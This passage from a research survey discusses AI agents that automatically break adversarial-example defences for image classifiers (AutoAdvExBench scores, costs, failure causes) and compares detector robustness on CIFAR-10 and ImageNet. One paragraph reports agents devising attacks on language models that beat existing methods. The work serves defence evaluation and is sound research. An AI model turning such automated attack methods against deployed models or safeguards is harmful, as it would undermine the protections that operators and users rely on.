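AI agents have since begun to do this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that produces adversarial versions of the images. It succeeds if the defended classifier's accuracy falls below half its accuracy on clean images. In the preprint of March 2025, the best agent on the published implementations broke 11 of the 51,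 and a different agent broke 18 of the 24 simplified ones.

By July the scores had risen considerably. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents together broke 37% of the published implementations and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published ones, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%.

The defences that survived were not necessarily robust. In the March tests, the best agent got only 31 of the 51 implementations to run in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22, so 29 of its 40 failures came before it could run a gradient attack. The most common obstacle to getting an implementation to run in a usable form was complicated code that alters the picture before classification. No agent broke any of the 16 implementations written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning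 library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. The collection also includes defences other than detectors, so 37% is not a success rate against detectors.

Agents can now do at least as well as these scores. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the paper argues that such automated research should be the minimum standard for testing a defence. Image defences should be easier to break, because simple gradient attacks work reliably against them but have worked much less well on language models, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes. The March tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so cost is no longer a good reason for designers to skip an outside attack.

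Several recent detectors score well on ImageNet, but mainly against oblivious attackers, and the independent tests described here cover older designs. The ImageNet detectors in those tests, Yu and colleagues' and the simpler steganalysis version, kept no useful detection rate. Newer detectors may do better in such tests, but we can't tell from their scores against standard attacks.

### What happens to the gap between datasets

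Feature squeezing offers the clearest comparison, because Yu and colleagues tested it on both datasets with and without an adaptive attacker. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught 89.2% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 73.7% on ImageNet, apparently when the attacker did not know about the detector, although the classifiers differed and the attacks may not have matched exactly. When the attacker adapted to the detector, with changes limited to about 25 grey levels, feature squeezing caught between 0.8% and 2.1% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.2% on ImageNet, compared with the 10% that flagging images at random would have caught on either dataset.

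The gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet almost disappears because detection collapses on both datasets. Yu and colleagues' detector had looked 12 points better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 in its designers' worst case, and that advantage vanished in the same way.

Detectors may still force attackers to add less distortion on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet tests could not measure this because they all used a fixed distortion limit. Some detectors did show such a gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kernel density forced an adaptive attacker to nearly double the perturbation on MNIST, while ordinary CW2 images already evaded it on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues expected larger datasets to be easier to attack, but they did not test any. Feature squeezing made attackers on CIFAR-10 use perturbations 2.8 times as large, and the same figure for ImageNet would show whether the detector gives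 less protection there.

Under adaptive attack, a detector's success rates can differ between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet only if it retains some robustness on at least one of them. Detectors trained on attacks against themselves retain some robustness on CIFAR-10. They would probably be weaker on ImageNet, where robust classifiers are much less accurate, but Tramèr and colleagues tested them only on CIFAR-10.
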